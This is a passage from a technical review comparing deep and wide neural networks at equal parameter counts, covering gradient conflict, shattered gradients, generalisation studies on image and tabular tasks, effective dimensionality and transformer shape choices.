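The main theorem concerns fully connected networks with normally distributed starting weights. The loss is the squared or logistic loss, the labels change smoothly with the inputs, and the $m$ training inputs are random points on a sphere in $d$ dimensions. The confusion then stays below a chosen $\zeta$ with a probability of at least

$$1 - L\,e^{-c_1 n^2} - m^2 \exp\left(-\frac{c_2\,(nd + n^2L)\,\zeta^2}{256\,L^2 (L+2)^4}\right)$$

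where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are constants. More width strengthens this guarantee and more depth weakens it. In a wide network, the exponent is roughly proportional to $n^2\zeta^2/L^5$. For plain versions of the running pair, the deep network would need a $\zeta$ nearly 50 times as large as the wide one to get the same exponent.

However, that factor compares guarantees rather than amounts of confusion, and a weaker lower limit on a probability doesn't prove that the probability itself is lower. The theorem also applies only before training starts. For linear networks with orthogonal starting weights, a similar guarantee doesn't depend on depth or width.

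The experiments are better evidence that depth increases conflict. Sankararaman and colleagues trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 without residual connections or batch normalisation, tuning the learning rate for each network and running each one five times. At twice a standard width, increasing the depth from 16 to 40 layers slowed training and made the most negative cosine more negative. At a depth of 16 layers, increasing the width from two to six times the standard had the opposite effects.

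These experiments do not isolate the effect of shape, because they also change the parameter count. Tripling the width multiplies the number of weights by about nine, and going from 16 to 40 layers multiplies it by about three. But parameter count can't explain both results, since widening reduced confusion and deepening increased it. Halving the width of the 9-layer network in the running pair and quadrupling its depth gives the plain 36-layer network, which has the same parameter count. If both trends held over that range, each change would increase confusion, so the 36-layer network should have more of it than the 9-layer one.

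A result on MNIST is consistent with this. A fully connected tanh network with 300 layers of 30 units had very high confusion and failed to train, while a 3-layer network of width 100 performed well with only slightly more than a third as many weights. But the 300-layer network had a depth-to-width ratio of 10, about 400 times the 0.024 of the billion-weight 36-layer network. Plain networks that deep and narrow have severe problems propagating signals, which may have caused the confusion.

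Residual connections and batch normalisation together kept confusion fairly low in networks of up to 100 layers trained on CIFAR-10. Either one alone reduced confusion, but it still grew with depth. Transformers combine residual connections with a different kind of normalisation, so the results for plain networks probably overstate how much depth affects confusion in transformers.

### Shattered gradients

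Gradients of different examples can also become uncorrelated without pointing in opposite directions. Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues showed this in *The Shattered Gradients Problem* (2017), using random networks that take a single number as input. They computed the slope of the output at 256 evenly spaced inputs. In a network with one hidden layer, neighbouring inputs had similar slopes. In a plain network with 24 layers of 200 units, the slopes looked like white noise, while a 50-layer residual network kept some of that similarity.

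The rate follows from counting active units. In a plain ReLU network, a weight variance of $2/n$ keeps the mean square of the backward slopes (the slopes of the output with respect to each unit) constant from layer to layer. For two different inputs, only units that are active for both contribute to the product of their slopes. If a quarter of the units are active for both, each layer multiplies the average product by $n \times \frac14 \times \frac2n = \frac12$. Because the mean square stays constant, the correlation between the slopes also halves at every layer.

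A residual connection adds 1 to each layer's factors for the mean square and the product. These become 2 and $\frac32$, so each layer multiplies the correlation by their ratio, $\frac34$. With batch normalisation as well, each new layer contributes a smaller share of the running sum, and the correlation falls only as $1/\sqrt{L}$.

| Type of network | Correlation | 9 layers | 36 layers | 100 layers |
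|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | $(1/2)^L$ | 0.002 | $1.5 \times 10^{-11}$ | $8 \times 10^{-31}$ |
| Residual, no normalisation | $(3/4)^L$ | 0.075 | 0.00003 | $3 \times 10^{-13}$ |
| Residual with batch normalisation | about $1/\sqrt{L}$ | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.1 |

Multiplying each layer's contribution by 0.1 raises the last value from 0.1 to 0.7. A related design multiplies the contribution by $1/\sqrt{L}$, as Depth-μP does, and the running sum by $\sqrt{1 - 1/L}$. The correlation is then $(1 - \frac{1}{2L})^L$, which is about 0.60 at both 9 and 36 layers, so in this theory a good choice of scales almost removes the difference between the two depths.

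The rates hold only at the start of training and assume that exactly a quarter of the units in each layer are active for both inputs. Balduzzi and colleagues found this was true on average with batch normalisation. Without it, the share rose with depth, so the correlation in a plain network should fall more slowly than $(1/2)^L$.

Width does not appear in these rates. It can still affect the gradients of the weights, because each of these combines an error with an activation. For a fully connected layer, the inner product of two examples' gradients is

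$$(a_i \cdot a_j)\,(\delta_i \cdot \delta_j)$$

where $a$ contains the layer's inputs and $\delta$ its errors. ReLU outputs are never negative, so in the hidden layers of a ReLU network any conflict has to come from the errors.

Gradients conflict when their correlation is negative, so a correlation near zero is not conflict. Sankararaman and colleagues describe the shattering result as increasingly negative correlation, but its formulas give positive values that shrink towards zero. They also found that wider networks had cosines closer to zero, which they consider an advantage because the network can then improve on each example without disturbing the others. Balduzzi and colleagues consider uncorrelated gradients harmful. Both views are reasonable. A network with many spare weights can fit unrelated examples separately, but for it to learn a pattern that examples share, training on one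 example has to help with others.

The less correlated the gradients of different examples are, the shorter their average is. The average of 128 uncorrelated gradients of equal length is only 9 per cent as long as a single gradient. If each pair has a correlation of 0.33, the average is 58 per cent as long. On CIFAR-10, the average gradient shrank much faster with depth in plain convolutional networks than in residual ones.

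To test whether shattering harms training, Balduzzi and colleagues removed it without adding residual connections. They gave each ReLU unit a partner that received the negative of its input, and started the pair with opposite outgoing weights so that the network was linear at first. These networks got steadily worse with depth, up to 198 layers, when given ordinary starting weights, but did about as well as residual networks when given the linear start. This is good evidence that the starting weights caused much of the difficulty, although the linear start also used orthogonal matrices, which help deep networks in other ways.

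### Gradient agreement in transformers

Recent work on transformers has mostly varied width or total size. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Width Scaling in Normalized Residual Networks*, trained 32-layer language models with widths from 512 to 3,072, using eight seeds per width. They took the gradient of the loss with respect to the last-layer activations, averaged it over each of two separate random samples of text, and counted how often the inner product of the two averages was zero or negative.

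| Sequences in each sample | Disagreement at width 512 | Disagreement at width 3,072 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28.5% | 22.7% |
| 2 | 15.7% | 9.7% |
| 4 | 5.2% | 1.4% |
| 8 | 0.7% | below 0.1% |

Wider models had less conflict, but the widest also had about 36 times as many weights in its layers as the narrowest. All widths used the same optimisation settings, so some of the difference may come from the learning rate suiting certain widths better. Sample size mattered much more than width. Increasing it from one sequence to eight nearly eliminated conflict even in the narrowest model.

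In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) studied interference between ordinary text and a rare task. They inserted 100 examples of an artificial comparison task into the training data every 100 batches. In a model with 20 million parameters, the cosine between the gradient from ordinary text and the direction that would improve the task had a mean of 0.10 and a spread of 0.09. In a model with one billion parameters, the mean was almost exactly zero and the spread was 0.02. The larger model also retained more of the task between insertions. Both models had 16 layers, so the comparison again doesn't separate the effect of width from that of parameter count. The cosine measurement covers only selected units in the first layer.

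The choice of measure can reverse the result. Mircea, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws*, measured how much the changes in loss on individual tokens, $\Delta\ell_i$, cancel out:

$$D = 1 - \frac{\left|\sum_i \Delta \ell_i\right|}{\sum_i \left|\Delta \ell_i\right|}$$

If one token's loss falls by 3 and another's rises by 2, the net change is 1 out of a total change of 5, so $D$ is $1 - 1/5 = 0.8$. In models with 14 to 472 million parameters, $D$ rose from about 0.5 to 0.95 as the fall in the loss slowed abruptly, at around step 5,000. That increase alone makes progress ten times slower. After the slowdown, larger models had a lower $D$. But when Mircea and colleagues applied the same formula to the gradients of individual weights and averaged over all weights, larger models had more conflict. They suggest that a larger model has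 more weights on which the gradients of different tokens still agree in sign, even if there is more conflict on the average weight.

Gradient conflict also varies by layer. *Prompt-Robust Language Models* (2026) reports an average cosine similarity of 0.54 between gradients for different wordings of the same tasks in Llama 3.2 1B. Conflict was strongest in the first layers, as *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) also found. An average over the whole network can therefore hide conflict near the input.

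No transformer study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured gradient conflict while trading depth for width at equal parameter count.

### Measuring conflict on a matched pair

The two small transformers proposed for measuring influence between layers, with 7.1 million weights each, would also work for measuring gradient conflict. Unrelated random gradients have cosines with a typical magnitude of about $1/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of weights, so this background level is the same in both networks. If one network were widened without reducing its depth, its background level would be lower.

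1. Tune the learning rate for each shape and train both with three seeds. Save checkpoints at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, as Mircea and colleagues did.
2. Choose six stages: before the first step, at step 32, at the end of the learning-rate warm-up, just before and just after the loss curve flattens, and at the end. Add a comparison at equal loss, because conflict changes as the loss falls.
3. At each stage, use the same 1,000 pairs of held-out sequences for both networks, with no sequence in more than one pair. Calculate each gradient from a single sequence, since averaging over eight would leave almost no conflict to measure.
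4. Switch off dropout, leave out the embeddings and calculate the cosine for each pair, both for the whole network and for each layer. Report the mean, the share of negative cosines, the fifth percentile and the minimum.
5. Copy the network, take one AdamW step on a training batch and calculate $D$ from the changes in loss on held-out tokens. AdamW rescales the gradient, so conflict between raw gradients may not match conflict between actual updates.

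Sankararaman and colleagues used 100 pairs of 128-image batches after each pass through CIFAR-10, and 1,000 pairs at the end of training on MNIST. The larger number is better for comparing network shapes. With 100 pairs per network, the difference between 28.5 and 22.7 per cent, for example, would have a standard error of about 6 percentage points, so chance could easily produce it. With 1,000 pairs, the standard error would be about 2 points. Both networks need the same number of pairs, because the minimum tends to fall as more pairs are sampled.

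At four bytes per entry, one gradient takes 28 megabytes in the small networks and about 4 gigabytes in the billion-weight pair, so the computer can process one pair of sequences at a time. *Sven* (2026) describes a faster method, which uses the product formula for fully connected layers to compute all the inner products in a batch from one forward and one backward pass. This method does not carry over directly to transformers because they apply each layer to every token, which makes a sequence's gradient a sum over many positions.

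Varying the batch size would help show whether conflict affects the loss. Larger batches average out differences between examples' gradients, so if conflict holds back the 36-layer network, larger batches should help it more than the 9-layer one. Each network needs its learning rate retuned at every batch size, and all runs need the same number of steps.

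## Comparing generalisation in fully connected and image networks

Influence between layers and conflict between gradients affect how a network trains, but two networks that train differently can still do equally well on new data. Most large tests of generalisation use small fully connected and image networks, because researchers can train thousands of them.

### The case that parameter count dominates

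The largest of these tests is BUTTER, a public dataset of training runs from the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory. *The BUTTER Zone* (Tripp, Perr-Sauer and colleagues, 2022) describes 483,000 configurations of fully connected networks, each trained 24 times on average.

The main experiment combined 13 tasks with 14 depths (2 to 20 hidden layers), 20 parameter counts (32 to about 34 million) and 8 layer profiles, which set how width changes from the first hidden layer to the last. Some profiles had equal widths, some narrowed towards the output, and some had a first layer up to 16 times as wide as the rest. Every combination ran 30 times, with 3,000 epochs (passes through the training data) per run. Networks were compared at equal parameter count, so deeper networks were narrower.

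Tripp and colleagues compared each network's lowest test loss. Parameter count had the strongest effect. Larger networks did better even when they had far more weights than needed to fit the training data, although the gains diminished. The layer profile made almost no difference. Depth had a mild effect, with a flat optimum between three and seven hidden layers, and deeper networks usually reached their lowest loss in fewer epochs. Networks with very different width-to-depth ratios reached good losses, but very deep, narrow networks did worse, and very shallow, wide ones did too, to a lesser extent.

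Few matched comparisons cover so many tasks, sizes and repeated runs, so this one is the strongest evidence that parameter count matters more than shape. However, the count varied by a factor of about one million and the depth by a factor of only ten, so count had far more opportunity to affect the results. When the parameter budget is fixed, even a mild effect of depth may be useful. The best depth also varied by task, which a median over all the tasks hides. Very shallow networks generalised best on MNIST, while deeper ones did better on a regression task called 201_pol.

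The learning rate also limits the comparison. The main experiment used 0.0001 for every network, but in a separate sweep of four rates, the best results came near 0.001 and larger networks were more sensitive to the rate. The low rate may also explain why deeper networks needed fewer epochs. Under the earlier estimate for residual networks trained with Adam, each step changes the output in proportion to $\eta L n$, which is $\eta\sqrt{NL}$ at a fixed parameter count $N \approx Ln^2$. A 12-layer network's output would therefore change twice as much per step as a 3-layer network's. If a similar rule holds for plain networks, part of the deeper networks' speed came from larger effective steps.

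Poor signal propagation may explain the failure of the deepest, narrowest networks. On a task with 8 input features, a network with 4,096 weights and 20 hidden layers has about 14 units per layer. Its depth-to-width ratio is 1.4, about 60 times that of the 36-layer language model. Even with the best weight variance, the typical signal passing through such a network before training shrinks to about 3 per cent of its original mean square.

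The tasks were also small, with 240 to 106,000 examples, and most consisted of tables of numbers. There appears to be no replication from 2025 or 2026 that tunes the learning rate for each network.

### Widening a network at a fixed number of weights

At a fixed depth and layer profile, the networks in BUTTER could gain parameters only by becoming wider, so its results can't separate the benefit of extra weights from that of extra width. Golubeva and colleagues separated the two by using wider networks and leaving out connections at random to offset the added width.

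In their largest experiment, they widened ResNet-18, an 18-layer residual network, and trained it on ImageNet. Width here is the number of channels in the first layer, each of which is the output of one small filter applied across the whole image. All the sparse networks had 11.7 million weights.

| Width | Weights in the dense network | Dense accuracy | Sparse accuracy | Connections kept in the sparse network |
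|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 11.7 million | 68.03% | – | – |
| 90 | 22.8 million | 69.11% | 69.56% | 51% |
| 128 | 45.7 million | 70.22% | 70.02% | 26% |
| 181 | 90.7 million | 70.91% | 70.66% | 13% |
| 256 | 180.6 million | 71.89% | 70.53% | 6% |

At a width of 181, the sparse network gained 2.63 percentage points over the original and the dense network gained 2.88. Widening therefore gave about 91 per cent of the improvement without any extra weights. At a width of 256, the sparse network's accuracy fell slightly while the dense network's kept rising. The sparse network's training accuracy also declined at about this width, so it probably had too few connections to train well.

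The gains were largest in small networks. On MNIST, widening a network with one hidden layer from 5 units to 80 or 160, while keeping 3,970 weights, raised its accuracy from about 90 to 96.3 per cent. A linear version improved to 92.7 per cent with 40 units. Golubeva and colleagues take the linear result as evidence that greater capacity isn't the only cause. This argument is weak, because a linear network with five hidden units can use only five patterns to separate ten classes, and widening removes that limit.

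The benefit of width also depends on what is reduced to keep the parameter count the same. When Golubeva and colleagues widened every other layer and narrowed the rest, accuracy did not improve on CIFAR-10 or its 100-class version, CIFAR-100, except slightly in a network with 180,000 weights.

Their explanation uses the part of the tangent kernel that belongs to the output weights. Before training, this part measures how similar the hidden layer's responses to two inputs are. They conjecture that a network does best when this kernel is closest to that of an infinitely wide network. For one hidden layer of $n$ ReLU units, $d$ inputs and a fraction $p$ of connections kept, the mean squared distance between the two kernels is about

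$$\frac{(1-\sqrt p)^2}{16\,p\,d}+\frac{0.225}{n}$$

Removing connections increases the first term, and adding units reduces the second. If $np$ stays fixed, the distance is smallest near $p = \sqrt{np/4d}$. With the same number of parameters as a dense 8-unit network on MNIST, which has 784 inputs, this gives $p \approx 0.05$ and a width of about 160. In the experiment, the smallest distance and the best test accuracy occurred at similar widths. This supports the conjecture, but only for one hidden layer. A kernel measured before training can't account for the features that a deep network learns during training.

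Later work mostly agrees that sparse widening helps. *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters* (2025) reports consistent gains in convolutional networks, deeper fully connected networks and classifiers built on image embeddings, with a constant number of nonzero weights. It offers a different explanation, that widening reduces interference between features that would otherwise share units. In artificial logic tasks, the gains were largest where this sharing was heaviest. In *Network Sparsity Unlocks the Scaling Potential of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), larger sparse networks also outperformed smaller dense ones with the same number of parameters. In *Random Sparse Lifts* (2025), sparse networks seemed to have a small advantage on MNIST, but the paper describes the gap as too small for any conclusion. It also notes that a sparse network must store the positions of its connections, which the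 parameter count leaves out.

Depth stayed the same throughout, so these results are not evidence that shallow networks generalise better. Widening an ordinary dense network at a fixed parameter count means removing layers, so dense networks of different depths need a separate comparison.

### Dense image networks at similar parameter counts

*Wide Residual Networks* (2016), by Sergey Zagoruyko and Nikos Komodakis, is an early study of the trade-off between depth and width in image recognition. It varied the width of residual networks by multiplying the number of channels in every layer. Later studies cite it as evidence that accuracy is usually best when depth and width are balanced.

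In *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2020) trained many networks of this family. They did not match parameter counts, but some of their networks are close in size. The counts below are approximate and are calculated from the standard design, which has 16, 32 and 64 channels in its three stages before widening.

| Network | Weights | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-100 accuracy |
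|---|---|---|---|
| 56 layers, standard width | 0.85 million | 94.2% | 73.3% |
| 14 layers, twice the width | 0.68 million | 94.1% | 72.9% |
| 110 layers, standard width | 1.7 million | 94.3% | 74.0% |
| 26 layers, twice the width | 1.5 million | 94.9% | 75.8% |
| 164 layers, standard width | 2.6 million | 94.4% | 73.9% |
| 14 layers, four times the width | 2.7 million | 95.4% | 77.0% |

In the smallest pair, the two networks did about equally well. In the largest pair, the wide network was 3.1 points better on CIFAR-100 with only 5 per cent more weights. Shape clearly mattered, at least with this training recipe. All the networks shared the same optimiser, batch size and number of epochs, so tuning each one separately could narrow the gap. Even the wide networks had at least 14 layers, so the comparison is between moderately deep and very deep networks.

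*Provable Memorization via Deep Neural Networks using Sub-linear Parameters* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2020) compares five residual networks with about 50,000 parameters each. At this size, a network with 28 blocks of 10 channels has about as many weights as one with 7 blocks of 20. Training accuracy rose with depth on both CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of house-number photos. Test accuracy rose with depth on SVHN but fell on CIFAR-10. So fitting the training data better can help or hurt accuracy on new data, depending on the task.

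Their theory explains why depth might help with fitting. Under a mild condition on the data, a deep network can memorise $m$ examples with a number of parameters proportional to $m^{2/3}$, while a ReLU network of fixed depth needs a number that grows almost as fast as $m$. But the deep construction needs weights whose precision increases with the size of the dataset, and no network with a fixed number of bits per weight can memorise $m$ examples with so few parameters. A width of 3 is enough in theory, but in practice networks with 5 channels failed to memorise CIFAR-10 and networks with 15 succeeded.

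Once networks had memorised the training data, adding width raised test accuracy more than adding depth did. This part of the experiment did not hold parameter count equal, and widening adds weights faster than deepening does, so some of the advantage of width may have come from the extra parameters.

One can also change depth by rearranging the same layers. Bermeitinger, Hrycej and Handschuh (2023), in *Make Deep Networks Shallow Again*, placed up to 32 residual convolutional layers either one after another or side by side. Two residual layers in sequence compute

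$$x + F_1(x) + F_2\big(x + F_1(x)\big)$$

while the parallel version computes $x + F_1(x) + F_2(x)$. The two have the same number of weights, but only the sequential version lets the second layer use the output of the first. Across 6,912 experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the losses were similar, and Bermeitinger and colleagues conclude that a wide, shallow network can potentially replace a deep one.

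The networks were too weak to support such a broad conclusion. With one filter per layer, the loss on CIFAR-10 stayed near 1.7 or 1.8, compared with 2.3 for guessing among ten classes. In the 16-layer version, about 70 per cent of the weights were in the final classification layer, which was the same in both arrangements. Adding filters lowered the training loss, but networks with more than four overfitted CIFAR-10, the sequential ones more severely.

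Recent matched tests of image models are rare. *Falcon Perception* (2026) compared five transformer shapes, each with about 300 million parameters. The 42-layer and 20-layer networks scored within one point of each other and above the other three. Theory offers little guidance so far. *Why and When Deep is Better than Shallow* (2025) derives a best depth for a fixed type of layer, but does not compare deep networks with wide, shallow ones that use equal resources.

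### Different mistakes at the same accuracy

Deep and wide networks with similar average accuracy can differ in which images they classify correctly. Nguyen and colleagues compared 100 copies of a 62-layer network with 100 copies of a 14-layer network twice as wide, all trained on CIFAR-10. The two groups' average accuracies were statistically indistinguishable, although the deep network had about 40 per cent more weights. But on some images one shape was consistently more accurate than the other, and these differences were much larger than those between two groups of networks with the same shape.

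On ImageNet, networks with extra layers in the third stage and networks with extra width there differed significantly in accuracy in 419 of the 1,000 classes. Chance alone would produce about 50 such differences.

| Group of classes | Wide networks | Deep networks |
|---|---|---|
| Structures and geological formations (68 classes) | 74.9% | 74.6% |
| Consumer goods (62 classes) | 72.1% | 72.4% |
| Dogs (118 classes) | 81.6% | 81.6% |

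The wide networks were better at scenes such as seashores and libraries, and the deep ones at consumer goods, but these differences, though real, were tiny. Class differences explained only 11 per cent of the variation between individual images, so most of the disagreement occurred within classes.

The internal representations differed too. Nguyen and colleagues compared layers with a measure called centred kernel alignment. For each layer, they made a table of how similar its activations are for every pair of test images, and then centred the table by subtracting its row and column averages. For two centred tables $K$ and $M$, the alignment is

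$$\frac{\sum_{ij} K_{ij}M_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{ij} K_{ij}^2\,\sum_{ij} M_{ij}^2}}$$

This is 1 if both layers consider the same images similar, and it allows comparisons between layers of different widths.

In very wide or very deep networks, many consecutive layers had nearly identical representations, which Nguyen and colleagues call block structure. It arises when one pattern accounts for most of the variation in a layer's activations and the following layers pass it on. Removing that pattern from the activations almost eliminated the block structure. Outside the blocks, wide and deep networks had similar representations at the same relative depth. Representations inside the blocks differed between networks, even between two training runs of the same design.

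Block structure depends on the size of the network relative to the dataset. When Nguyen and colleagues reduced the training data, the blocks appeared in narrower and shallower networks. On CIFAR-100, a harder task, they appeared only at greater depths than on CIFAR-10. Block structure is therefore a sign of excess capacity, and either depth or width can cause it. In a blog post about the study, Nguyen (2021) leaves open whether it also occurs outside image classification.

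### Effective dimensionality

If networks with equal parameter counts generalise differently, another number might predict their test results better. Maddox, Benton and Wilson (2020), in *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models*, propose effective dimensionality, which estimates how many directions in the space of weights the training data have determined. It uses the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of the matrix of loss curvatures, each of which is the curvature along one direction:

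$$N_{\text{eff}} = \sum_i \frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i + z}$$

The constant $z$ is the curvature at which a direction counts as half determined. Suppose a network has three weights, its curvature eigenvalues are 100, 1 and 0.01, and $z$ is 1. The three terms are then 0.99, 0.50 and 0.01, which add up to an effective dimensionality of 1.5. The data determine the first direction almost completely, half determine the second and barely determine the third.

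Maddox and colleagues demonstrated free directions in a small classifier with 2,181 parameters. Moving the weights along the 500 flattest directions, by half the length of the weight vector, did not change the classification of any point. A move about a hundred times smaller along the three steepest directions substantially changed the boundary between the classes.

Maddox and colleagues then varied the depth and width of convolutional networks on CIFAR-100. Networks with equal parameter counts, from 100,000 to 1.6 million, differed in test loss. Wide, shallow networks fitted the training data but had higher test loss and effective dimensionality than deeper ones. They conclude that depth helps a network compress the data, an idea related to the low-rank bias of deep networks. This doesn't necessarily contradict the advantage of width in the ResNet table, where the wide networks were at least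 14 layers deep.

The next table shows how closely several measures tracked these networks' performance on new data. It includes only networks with a training loss below 0.1. The path norm multiplies the squared weights along each path through the network, adds up the products and takes the square root. The flatness measure is based on how much random noise must be added to the weights to raise the training error by 0.1, and is higher when less noise is needed.

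| Measure | Correlation with test loss | Correlation with test error |
|---|---|---|
| Effective dimensionality | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Logarithm of the path norm | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| Path norm | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| Flatness, noise scaled to each weight | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Flatness, equal noise for every weight | −0.86 | −0.79 |

Effective dimensionality was a good predictor, but the logarithm of the path norm did about as well. Maddox and colleagues prefer effective dimensionality because it is easier to interpret, and they tried the logarithm only after the ordinary path norm performed poorly. The correlations were computed across networks of many sizes, so they don't show how well either measure ranks two networks with the same parameter count.

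A more basic objection is that the curvature can change while the network's function stays the same. *A Reparameterization-Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) explains that multiplying one layer of a ReLU network by a positive number and dividing another by the same number leaves every output unchanged. For example, the loss $(1-w_1w_2)^2/2$ is lowest when the two weights multiply to 1, and its only nonzero curvature there is $w_1^2 + w_2^2$. This is 2 for the weights (1, 1) and about 100 for (10, 0.1). With $z = 1$, effective dimensionality rises from 0.67 to 0.99, although both networks compute the same function. *Unveiling the Hessian's Connection to the Decision Boundary* (2023) demonstrates the same effect in a trained ReLU network.

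Maddox and colleagues acknowledge this problem and compare only networks with the same parameterisation. This restriction is reasonable when width changes but harder to satisfy when depth changes, because the networks then have different numbers of layers to rescale. *Flatness is a False Friend* (2020) raises a related concern about an earlier large study, in which a measure based on the largest curvature correlated strongly with both generalisation and depth. Such a measure can seem to predict test results only because depth affects both the measure and the results.

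*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) recommends effective dimensionality as a useful intuition, but notes that it does not by itself put a limit on the test error. A newer measure, the Riemannian dimension in *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), also falls as networks become wider. Increasing the width of a fully connected network from 64 to 1,024 raised its parameter count from 6.0 million to 14.2 million and lowered its Riemannian dimension from 64 million to 53 million. But the gap between training and test error hardly changed, going from 0.0205 to 0.0215, so the lower dimension did not correspond to better generalisation.

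### What to measure beyond average accuracy

Comparisons of network shapes should report both training and test results. In the experiments by Park and colleagues, the deepest network fitted CIFAR-10 best and generalised worst, and test accuracy alone would not have been enough to show this. Tripp and colleagues took the lowest test loss over a whole run, and Golubeva and colleagues took the highest test accuracy. Choosing the stopping point from test results in this way makes the scores somewhat optimistic and can favour a network whose results fluctuate more. Using a separate validation set avoids this.

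In BUTTER, test loss generally varied more between runs as depth increased, most clearly in small networks. If a deep and a wide network have the same median loss, the wide one may therefore be the safer choice for anyone who can train only one network.

Comparing errors by class and by example shows whether two network shapes are interchangeable. The disagreement between shapes should be measured against the disagreement between runs of the same shape, since two runs of one network also make different mistakes. Detecting a small difference between shapes on a single class takes many runs. In the ImageNet experiment, with five runs per network, the standard error of the difference on scenes would be about 0.3 percentage points, as large as the difference itself.

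Networks with equal accuracy can also differ in how easily a small change to the input changes their output. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) measures this as class stability, roughly the distance from an input to the nearest boundary between classes. In four-layer fully connected networks, stability rose with width on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, but so did the parameter count. In 8-layer networks on MNIST, stability first fell with width. The paper attributes the fall to unequal training times, because training continues to move the boundaries away from the examples even after the network classifies all of them correctly. When every width trained for seven epochs, stability rose with width across the whole range. Comparisons of stability therefore need equal training time as well as equal parameter counts.

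## Choosing depth and width for a transformer of fixed size

Most discussions of transformer shape start from a 2020 result by Kaplan and colleagues. They held the parameter count fixed, excluding embeddings, and varied the ratio of width to depth about 40-fold, and the loss changed by only a few per cent. For example, a network with 6 layers and a width of 4,288 came within 3 per cent of the loss of one with 48 layers and a width of 1,600. The 36-layer and 9-layer networks of the running example differ in this ratio by a factor of only eight, so by this result their losses should also be within a few per cent of each other.

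Whether 3 per cent is small depends on what one compares it with. The models ranged from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, and over that range size matters far more than shape. But the loss falls very slowly with size, as $N^{-0.076}$, so a small improvement is worth many parameters. A network with a 3 per cent penalty would need

$$1.03^{1/0.076} \approx 1.48$$

times as many parameters to catch up, and even a 1 per cent penalty is worth 14 per cent more parameters. At 1.5 billion parameters the fitted loss is about 2.3 nats, so 3 per cent is 0.07 nats. That is three times the difference that Wang and colleagues found between standard transformers with 16 and 32 layers.

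### Early evidence for depth

Yoav Levine and colleagues disputed the weak dependence later in 2020, in *Limits to Depth Efficiencies of Self-Attention*. They measured what attention layers can represent by how strongly the output can depend on interactions between two groups of inputs. Up to a depth that grows with the logarithm of the width, adding layers raises this measure much faster than widening does. Beyond that depth, the two help about equally. From a set of trained language models, they estimated the threshold as

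$$\ln n \approx 5.04 + 0.0555\,L$$

Each doubling of the width therefore supports about 12 more layers. The 36-layer network has a width of 1,530, which supports 41 layers, so it is close to its threshold. The 9-layer network has a width of 3,060, which supports 54 layers, so it is far too shallow. GPT-3's width of 12,288 supports 79 layers, which is somewhat fewer than the 96 it has but far more than the 23 that Fahim and Karim allow.

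In 2021, Yi Tay and colleagues reported in *Scale Efficiently* that models with similar pretraining losses could perform differently after fine-tuning, and that deep, narrow models tended to do better. Some of their redesigned models performed as well as a standard model that had twice as many parameters.

Jackson Petty and colleagues (2023) traded depth for width in transformers of three fixed sizes: 41, 134 and 374 million parameters. They fine-tuned the models on tasks that require compositional generalisation, the ability to understand new combinations of familiar words and structures. Deeper models did better, even after allowing for their lower language modelling loss, but the benefit of each further layer shrank quickly. Because running time also grows roughly in proportion to the number of layers, they recommended making transformers shallower than usual.

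### Recent tests with language models

Li and colleagues found that a 36-layer network had a higher average score than its 9-layer counterpart across six benchmarks, which cover exam questions in English and Chinese, science questions and everyday reasoning. They therefore used 36 layers in Index-1.9B. They did not establish at what depth the benefit stops.

Benchmark averages can exaggerate a small difference in learning. While training Index-1.9B, Li and colleagues saw its scores on two exam benchmarks stay near 26 and 27 per cent for a trillion tokens, little better than guessing among four answers. The scores then rose to about 33 and 36 per cent within 200 billion tokens, although the data had not changed. If one shape makes such a jump slightly before another, it can lead by several points for a while. The 36-layer network led consistently during training, so this is less likely to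 be the whole explanation, but comparing losses would be more informative.

McLeish and colleagues fitted several scaling laws to their Gemstones models. The recommended shape depended on which checkpoints they included in the fit and on how they measured compute. Deeper models performed better for a fixed number of operations, while wider ones performed better for a fixed number of GPU hours.

The design of the residual connections also affects which shape works best, and the best shape for a given design can change with model size. *Depth Memory* (2026) repeated the matched comparisons of Wang and colleagues at 400 million and 1.6 billion parameters with a new design called LDM. At 400 million, LDM did best with a moderate balance of depth and width. At 1.6 billion, its loss fell steadily with depth over the range tested. Hyper-connections, a design that mixes several parallel residual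 streams, improved with depth at the smaller size but not at the larger one.

### Deep networks for planning routes

The largest advantage for depth comes from a different task, the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities. In *Efficient Decoder Scaling Strategy for Neural Routing Solvers*, Luo, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained transformers to choose one city at a time and measured the gap, which is the percentage by which the network's route is longer than a conventional solver's. On routes through 100 cities, a network with 42 layers, a width of 128 and 9.0 million parameters had a gap of 0.070 per cent. A wider network with 6 layers and 21.0 million parameters had a gap of 0.190 per cent, and another with 12 layers and 41.5 million parameters had a gap of 0.083 per cent.

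They also compared three networks of nearly equal size, each with four times the depth and half the width of the one before. The two networks in the running example differ in the same way.

| Layers | Width | Parameters | Gap, 100 cities | Gap, 1,000 cities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 128 | 1.32 million | 0.464% | 2.172% |
| 24 | 64 | 1.29 million | 0.297% | 1.259% |
| 96 | 32 | 1.30 million | 0.184% | 0.991% |

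All the networks had trained on 100 cities, so the last column also tests generalisation to larger problems. The deepest network was best on both.

Luo and colleagues summarise their main experiment with a formula in which doubling the depth-to-width ratio at a fixed parameter count reduces the gap to 76 per cent of its previous value. The ratio rises eightfold between rows of the table, so the formula predicts a reduction to about 44 per cent. The measured figures for 100 cities are 64 and 62 per cent, so the formula overstates the benefit of depth in the matched test. It also can't be used to find a best depth, because the gap it predicts always shrinks as the network gets deeper.

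All the models had the same learning rate, so some of the difference may come from that rate suiting some models better than others. Choosing a route may also benefit more from many successive steps of computation than predicting text does.

### Loss and sensitivity in 152 small transformers

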